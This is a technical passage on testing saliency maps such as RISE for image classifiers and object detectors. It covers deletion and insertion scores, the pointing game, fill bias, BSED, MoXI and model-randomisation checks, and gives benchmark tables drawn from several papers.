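Whether the model would still recognise the dog if a hand covered its head is a question about a nearly complete image. Leave-one-out tests this directly, with 50 forward passes for 49 regions, but it gives redundant regions little credit. In the earlier photograph of two dogs, where either one is enough, it gives each dog only 0.047. A weighted Banzhaf value at p = 0.8 still concentrates on mostly intact images, but it gives each dog 0.219 because the other dog is sometimes hidden.

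A low keep probability suits an auditor who wants to know whether a lawn can produce a "dog" score without a dog. It shows how a region affects the score when few other regions are visible, although this is also when the fill influences the result most. Beta Shapley (4, 1) also emphasizes small coalitions but still gives some weight to larger ones, and its parameters need justification just as p does.

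The Shapley value is the only semivalue whose attributions always sum to the score being divided, here 0.80. It also gives every coalition size equal weight, so it suits a user with no reason to prefer one size. If only the ranking of regions matters, the Banzhaf value is the most robust to errors in the scores, and RISE estimates it at its default setting.

No single one of these averages shows whether a region switches from helping to harming. A user can check for this by comparing maps at a low and a high p, or by comparing Shapley values with leave-one-out. The least core is worth using when several regions may be hiding one another's harm and the image has few enough regions (up to about 16) to score every coalition.

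## Testing whether a map is right

Comparing maps from independent draws of masks shows whether an estimate has settled, but two runs can produce similar maps that are both uninformative. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real photograph, so researchers test the map itself indirectly. Some remove or restore pixels in the order the map ranks them and record the model's score. Others check whether the map highlights the object that people see, or whether it changes when they alter the model.

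### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores along with RISE. The *deletion score* takes four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Record the probability of the chosen class for the full image.
3. Set the next batch of pixels in the ranking to a constant colour, and record the probability again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the whole image has that colour, then measure the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed.

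If the model relies on the top-ranked pixels, the probability falls early and the area is small.

The *insertion score* instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, and measures the area under the same kind of curve. A larger area is better because it means that a few pixels were enough to bring the probability back.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred background in the insertion test because restoring pixels on a plain one creates sharp edges that can mislead the classifier. Blurring reduces this problem, and it also gave every method a higher insertion score. They did not use blurring in the deletion test because it would remove too little information. A good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

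The *pointing game* compares the map with human annotations. A map counts as a hit if its highest point lies inside the box people drew around the object. The accuracy is the fraction of attempts that are hits, averaged over the object classes. This test uses only one point of the map, and it assumes that the model relies on the object. If a classifier uses the lawn to recognise dogs, a correct map has its highest point on the lawn and counts as a miss.

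### The results from 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues measured deletion and insertion on the ImageNet validation images. The sliding-window method in their comparison hides one 64-by-64-pixel square at a time.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
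| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE had the best value in every column. Over three runs with new masks, its scores had standard deviations between 0.0005 and 0.0025, so most of its leads were much larger than the sampling noise. The exception is deletion on VGG16, where RISE led LIME by 0.0034 and the standard deviation was 0.0025. RISE also used four to eight times as many forward passes as LIME, so the two were not compared at equal computation.

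For the pointing game, Petsiuk and colleagues used VOC and COCO, two collections of photographs with boxes around the objects. The competing methods all had access to the network's internals.

| Model | Data set | RISE | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | VOC | 87.33% | 80.00% |
| VGG16 | COCO | 50.71% | 49.60% |
| ResNet-50 | VOC | 88.94% | 90.60% |
| ResNet-50 | COCO | 55.58% | 58.40% |

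These figures date from 2018 and are not a current ranking. Sakowicz later got lower insertion scores for RISE, and the trained explainer Salvage ranked patches better than RISE on all four of its data sets.

### Why deletion and insertion can disagree

In the dog picture, a RISE map made at p = 0.2 ranks the regions head, grass, body, while one made at p = 0.5 ranks them head, body, grass. Removing or restoring one region per step gives four scores for each order. The area is the sum of these scores, with the first and last halved, divided by the number of steps, which is three.

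| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, G, B (p = 0.2) | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0 | 0.333 | 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.467 |
| H, B, G (p = 0.5) | 0.80, 0.40, 0.30, 0 | 0.367 | 0, 0.40, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.567 |

The map at p = 0.2 has the better deletion score, and the map at p = 0.5 has the better insertion score. Of the six possible orders, H, G, B has the smallest deletion area and H, B, G has the largest insertion area, so no map of this picture can have the best score on both.

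The two orders differ in only one coalition per curve. After two deletions, the image shows either the body alone, which scores 0.20, or the grass alone, which scores 0.30. The deletion score thus compares the two regions on their own, and the grass scores higher. After two insertions, the image shows either the head with the grass, at 0.60, or the head with the body, at 0.90. The body adds more to the head than the grass does, and this is the difference that the insertion score measures.

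The same reasoning applies to any two neighbours in a ranking, as long as both tests use the same fill. Swapping them changes one coalition in each curve. The effect on the insertion score depends on how much each region adds to all the regions ranked above the pair, and the effect on the deletion score depends on how much each adds to all those ranked below. Near the top of the ranking, the insertion score therefore depends on what regions add to a nearly empty image, and the deletion score on what they add to a nearly complete one. Near the bottom, this is reversed.

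A weighting has an advantage if it emphasises the coalitions in which a test compares closely ranked regions. In the dog picture, those regions are at the bottom of the ranking, so a low p does better on the deletion score. With 49 regions, each curve passes through only 50 of the 563 trillion coalitions. A Banzhaf or Shapley value can therefore be exactly right as an average and still give a poor curve on those 50.

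Both scores also depend only on the order of a map's values. The Shapley values, the Banzhaf values and the uncentred RISE map at p = 0.5 all rank the dog picture's regions as head, body, grass, so all three get the same deletion and insertion scores. *Infidelity*, one of the measures in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, tests the values themselves. For regions, it is the average squared difference, over random sets of hidden regions, between the drop in the model's score and the sum of the hidden regions' attributions. Over all eight coalitions of the dog picture, it is 0.011 for the Shapley values, 0.014 for the Banzhaf values and 0.371 for the uncentred RISE map, whose offset makes every predicted drop too large.

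### When the map and the test share a fill

If RISE hides regions with grey and the deletion test also replaces pixels with grey, both measure the model's response to grey patches. Suppose a classifier gives a lower "dog" score whenever the centre of the image is grey, whatever was there before. RISE then gives the centre a high attribution, and the deletion curve falls steeply when the test greys it out. The map and the test agree, but neither shows that the classifier uses the content of the centre. A method that hides nothing, such as Grad-CAM, does not get this advantage.

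In experiments by Blücher and colleagues, Shapley values did better when they used the same fill as the test, which suggests that matching the test's fill gives a map an advantage. Brunke and colleagues also conclude that scores based on removing pixels are not robust to the choice of fill. They dispute that constant grey is the best fill for deletion and that blur is the best for insertion.

The easiest remedy is to repeat the test with a different fill from the one used to make the map. If the map's lead over other methods disappears, the shared fill probably caused that lead. Generated fills keep the altered images closer to real photographs, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the user must then check the generator too.

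Another remedy is to retrain the classifier, so that images with missing pixels are no longer unfamiliar to it. In *ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain), researchers remove the top-ranked share of pixels from every image, train a new model on the result, and measure its accuracy. They do the same with randomly chosen pixels. If the maps identify useful pixels, removing them should reduce accuracy much more than random removal. This takes a full round of training for each point on the curve, and it tests a new model instead of the original. If a photograph contains two dogs and the map highlights only the one the original model used, the new model can learn from the other. It may also learn to recognise classes by the shape of the removed area.

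Planting a cue lets researchers know part of what a correct map should show. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a protocol for text in which researchers add an artificial shortcut to the training data, verify that the model uses it, and check whether the attributions rank it near the top. Nagarajan and colleagues used a similar device for images, a red marker on pet photographs.

### An audit on industrial images

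In May 2026, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compared RISE with methods that use a network's internals. The main data set, WM-811K, contains maps of semiconductor wafers showing which chips passed or failed. Four networks sorted the wafers into nine classes, eight of them defect patterns. The networks were ResNet18 with an added attention module, DenseNet121, and two transformers, Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny.

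Each network had a "native" method suited to its structure, which was Grad-CAM for the first three and *attention rollout* for ViT-Tiny. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to trace how much each patch contributes. RISE used 4,000 masks on an eight-by-eight grid with p = 0.5. The deletion and insertion tests used zero as the fill and were run on 198 wafers per network.

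| Network | RISE deletion | Native deletion | RISE insertion | Native insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.091 | 0.486 | 0.858 | 0.531 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.130 | 0.544 | 0.823 | 0.501 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.096 | 0.432 | 0.823 | 0.480 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.093 | 0.221 | 0.818 | 0.689 |

RISE did better in all eight comparisons. Its deletion scores were also close together, which the paper takes as evidence that the explanation methods, not the networks, caused the large differences between the native scores.

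The size of RISE's lead is less certain. RISE and the tests used the same fill, and Grad-CAM was a weak competitor on these small 64 by 64 pixel images. Grad-CAM's map for Swin-Tiny had only two by two cells before enlargement, and its maps for ResNet18 highlighted the upper left corner of nearly every wafer, whatever the defect. The ResNet18 maps still scored 0.834 out of 1 for stability under small changes to the image, so a map can be stable because it hardly depends on the image.

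The audit repeated the deletion test with a blurred fill, but only for the native methods. ViT-Tiny's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and its native method went from best to third. ResNet18's score rose only from 0.486 to 0.559, which put it first. The paper suggests that blurring leaves traces of small defects in place, which penalises a map that locates them precisely. The audit did not test whether RISE would have kept its lead with this fill.

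The second data set, MVTec AD, contains colour photographs of objects and materials such as transistors and leather. The same four types of network learned to tell flawless items from defective ones. Human annotators had outlined the defects, so the audit could also measure the overlap between each map and the defect (higher is better). The table gives the results for 200 defective items, with RISE before the native method in each cell.

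| Network | Deletion | Insertion | Overlap with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.886 / 0.413 | 0.905 / 0.846 | 0.165 / 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.709 / 0.509 | 0.927 / 0.909 | 0.162 / 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.938 / 0.671 | 0.937 / 0.944 | 0.206 / 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.656 / 0.770 | 0.792 / 0.855 | 0.116 / 0.244 |

RISE had a worse deletion score than the native method for three of the four networks. The map that scored better on deletion scored worse on insertion for every network except DenseNet121, where Grad-CAM scored better on both although RISE overlapped more with the defects. The choice of measure could therefore reverse the conclusion about which map is better.

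The researchers suspected that cells 32 pixels wide were too coarse for small defects, so they tried finer grids. The table gives the deletion scores for RISE.

| Grid | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | DenseNet121 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.886 | 0.709 | 0.938 | 0.656 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.893 | 0.855 | 0.960 | 0.989 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.839 | 0.795 | 0.939 | 0.914 |

Only ResNet18 scored better with the finest grid than with the coarsest. The results for the finer grids come from 50 images instead of 200, and the paper did not test other numbers of masks or other fills. The finest grid has 1,024 cells instead of 64, so it would need many more masks for an equally precise map. The networks may also have mistaken patches of fill on flawless surfaces for defects, in which case nearly every masked image would get a high "defective" score and the scores would contain little information about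 the real defect.

### Random masks and Shapley values on object detectors

Two maps of the same prediction can differ for many reasons besides the weighting of coalitions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. It recommends checking first that the methods use the same score and regions, then that they use the same fill, and then that sampling error is small. A disagreement is worth reporting as one between the methods only if it remains after these checks.

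Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023), in *BSED*, made a comparison that meets most of these conditions. They explained an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, needs a score that covers both the box and the label. Kuroki and Yamasaki run the detector on the masked image and compute, for each detection,

score = (overlap of the two boxes) × (probability of the original label)

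where the overlap is the area that the new and the original box share, divided by the area that they cover together. The highest of these scores becomes v(S). If the best detection overlaps the original box by 0.8 and gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, then v(S) is 0.40.

Their method, BSED, estimates Shapley values from the same kind of masks. For each keep probability, it computes

[ mean of (score × mask) − mean score × mean mask ] / [ mean mask × (1 − mean mask) ]

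This is a centred RISE map divided by 1 − p, so it estimates the weighted Banzhaf values. BSED then averages these estimates over K evenly spaced keep probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for K = 4). By Owen's formula, this average approaches the Shapley values as K grows.

Kuroki and Yamasaki tested the methods on a tenth of the COCO validation images, using the YOLOv5s detector. The table's figures for focus on the object come from an energy-based pointing game, which measures how much of the attribution falls inside the object's box instead of checking only the highest point.

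| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Focus on the object | Gap from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.142 | 0.496 | 0.215 | not given |
| D-RISE, p = 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.636 | 0.205 | not given |
| BSED, K = 1 (p = 0.5) | 0.037 | 0.642 | 0.211 | 0.511 |
| BSED, K = 2 | 0.034 | 0.660 | 0.227 | 0.298 |
| BSED, K = 4 | 0.034 | 0.667 | 0.244 | 0.184 |

D-RISE and BSED with K = 1 had almost the same deletion and insertion scores. The RISE identity predicts this, because both methods rank regions by their Banzhaf values if the masks are binary and the estimates exact. Using more keep probabilities raised the insertion score and the focus on the object, but hardly changed the deletion score. The results on VOC followed the same pattern.

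Kuroki and Yamasaki attribute the gain to differences in how much masking each object needs. If a small or difficult object vanishes from nearly every image at p = 0.5, nearly all the scores are low and the map is mostly noise, but a higher p can still produce useful scores. However, BSED with K = 4 took 174 seconds for one map and D-RISE took 47, which suggests BSED ran the detector nearly four times as often. The extra masks also reduce noise, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from the weighting.

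The last column gives the average difference between the sum of the attributions and the detector's score for the full image. For exact Shapley values, this gap would be zero if the detector gave a black image a score of zero. Even with K = 4, the gap is 0.184, and the score cannot exceed 1. BSED is therefore a rough approximation to the Shapley values, and users should be careful about reading its attributions as exact shares of the score.

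Kuroki and Yamasaki also tested the null-player property, using patches that change the score by less than 0.005 when hidden. The average attribution of a pixel in these patches was 0.330 for D-RISE and about 0.0000014 for BSED with K = 4. Most of this difference arises because D-RISE's uncentred map gives even a null player a positive value, while BSED divides the value of each patch among its 1,024 pixels. A patch that changes nothing when hidden alone may also not be a null player, because another patch may contain the same information.

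### Important groups of regions

Ranking regions one at a time can miss the best group even if every attribution is exact. Suppose an image has three tiles that show the digits 7, 7 and 3, and the score is the sum of the distinct digits visible. Each 7 has a Shapley value of 3.5, because the two share the credit, and the 3 has a value of 3. The Banzhaf values are the same. The two 7s therefore rank highest, but together they score only 7, while a 7 and the 3 would score 10. This example is a small version of a test in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* by Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera.

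The MoXI method builds up the group one region at a time. It first shows the region that scores highest alone, then at each step adds the remaining region that gives the highest score together with those already visible. This accounts for interactions, because a region that repeats information already visible adds little to the score. A second version starts from the full image and at each step hides the region whose removal leaves the lowest score.

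In the dog picture, the first version picks the head, then the body, then the grass, which is the order with the best insertion area. The second picks the head, then the grass, then the body, which is the order with the best deletion area. MoXI avoids the disagreement between the two tests by producing a separate order for each.

Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on a small vision transformer with 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly. Each photograph had 196 patches, and they dropped the tokens of hidden patches instead of filling them. They measured how many photographs the model still classified correctly with only 4% of the patches (about eight) visible.

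| Patches chosen by | Accuracy with 4% visible |
|---|---|
| MoXI | 90% |
| Shapley value | 25% |
| Attention rollout | 4% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% |

In some photographs, MoXI selected patches of the background as well as the object. For a duck on the sea, it included some of the water, while the other methods concentrated on the duck. The model reached a confident classification from fewer patches when they included both object and background.

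MoXI has an advantage in this test because it searches directly for patches that raise the score when few are visible. The Shapley values were also only estimates, with a sampling size of 200. In a more independent test, Sumiyasu and colleagues took the order from the deletion version and covered the patches with strong noise or fog instead of removing them. MoXI's order still reduced the accuracy faster than the others, so its advantage did not depend only on sharing a removal method with the test.

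The comparison did not include RISE, but the digit example applies to any map that ranks regions by their separate values. MoXI does not replace such a map, because it ranks patches without giving each one a value. It needs 1,540 forward passes to find the first eight of 196 patches and 19,306 to rank them all.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two ways to check this. The *model-randomisation check* replaces the network's weights with random values, all at once or layer by layer, and recomputes the map. The *data-randomisation check* trains a network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps stay nearly the same, they do not depend on what the model has learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method, failed both checks.

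The survey's table of published evidence has no results for RISE, LIME or Kernel SHAP, the main removal-based methods. The table includes a note that the RISE paper used other tests.

Lin and colleagues point out that removal-based maps depend only on the scores a model produces, so two models with the same scores for every possible image always get the same map. Some other methods lack this property because they also depend on how the network is built. Lin and colleagues derive upper limits on how much a small change in the model can change the map. These limits do not show whether a large change in the model changes the map enough, which is what the randomisation check tests.

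The check takes some care with RISE. Suppose that the randomised network gives every masked image the same score, so that its exact map is flat. If the user draws the same masks for both networks, a region that was visible unusually often gets a slightly higher value in both uncentred maps. Among regions that affect neither network, the correlation between the two maps is then about

mean score / √(mean squared score)

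where both means refer to the original network. With a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, as in the earlier noise example, this is 0.4 / √0.20 = 0.89. The maps look alike in these regions only because they share their masks. Centring the scores or drawing new masks for the second network removes this correlation.

The maps of the original and randomised networks should correlate far less than two independent maps of the original network do. If those two maps already differ a lot, a low correlation after randomisation may be due to sampling noise alone. A method can pass this check and still give poor explanations, for example by spreading credit to the wrong regions.

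### What a published map should state

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It does not present the checklist as an agreed standard. Its examples are for other methods, but the items apply to a RISE map as follows.

| Item | What to state for a RISE map |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and score | The network, its training data, the class, and whether the score is a probability or a logit |
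| 2. Regions and display | The grid size, and any centring, rescaling, clipping or smoothing of the map |
| 3. Reference | The fill, and whether the mask comes before or after preprocessing |
| 4. Meaning of "hidden" | The keep probability and the shape of the masks, including soft edges |
| 5. Sampling design | Whether the program draws regions independently, and which estimator it uses |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Which properties hold, and that the values do not add up to the full score |
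| 7. Sampling error | The number of masks, the random seeds, and the agreement between independent runs |
| 8. Randomisation check | The result of at least one of the two checks |
| 9. Other tests | At least one measure of how well the map reflects the model, and one of its stability |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Problems likely to affect this case, such as unfamiliar masked images |

Item 9 covers deletion and insertion scores, which need to be reported with the fill used to compute them so that readers can see whether it matches the fill used for the map. Reporting both scores also helps, because giving only the better one hides any disagreement between them.

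Much of this fits into a caption. For a map of the dog photograph, it could read: "RISE map for the probability of 'dog', ResNet-50, 7 × 7 grid, p = 0.5, 8,000 masks, grey fill after preprocessing, centred scores, correlation of 0.94 between two independent runs."
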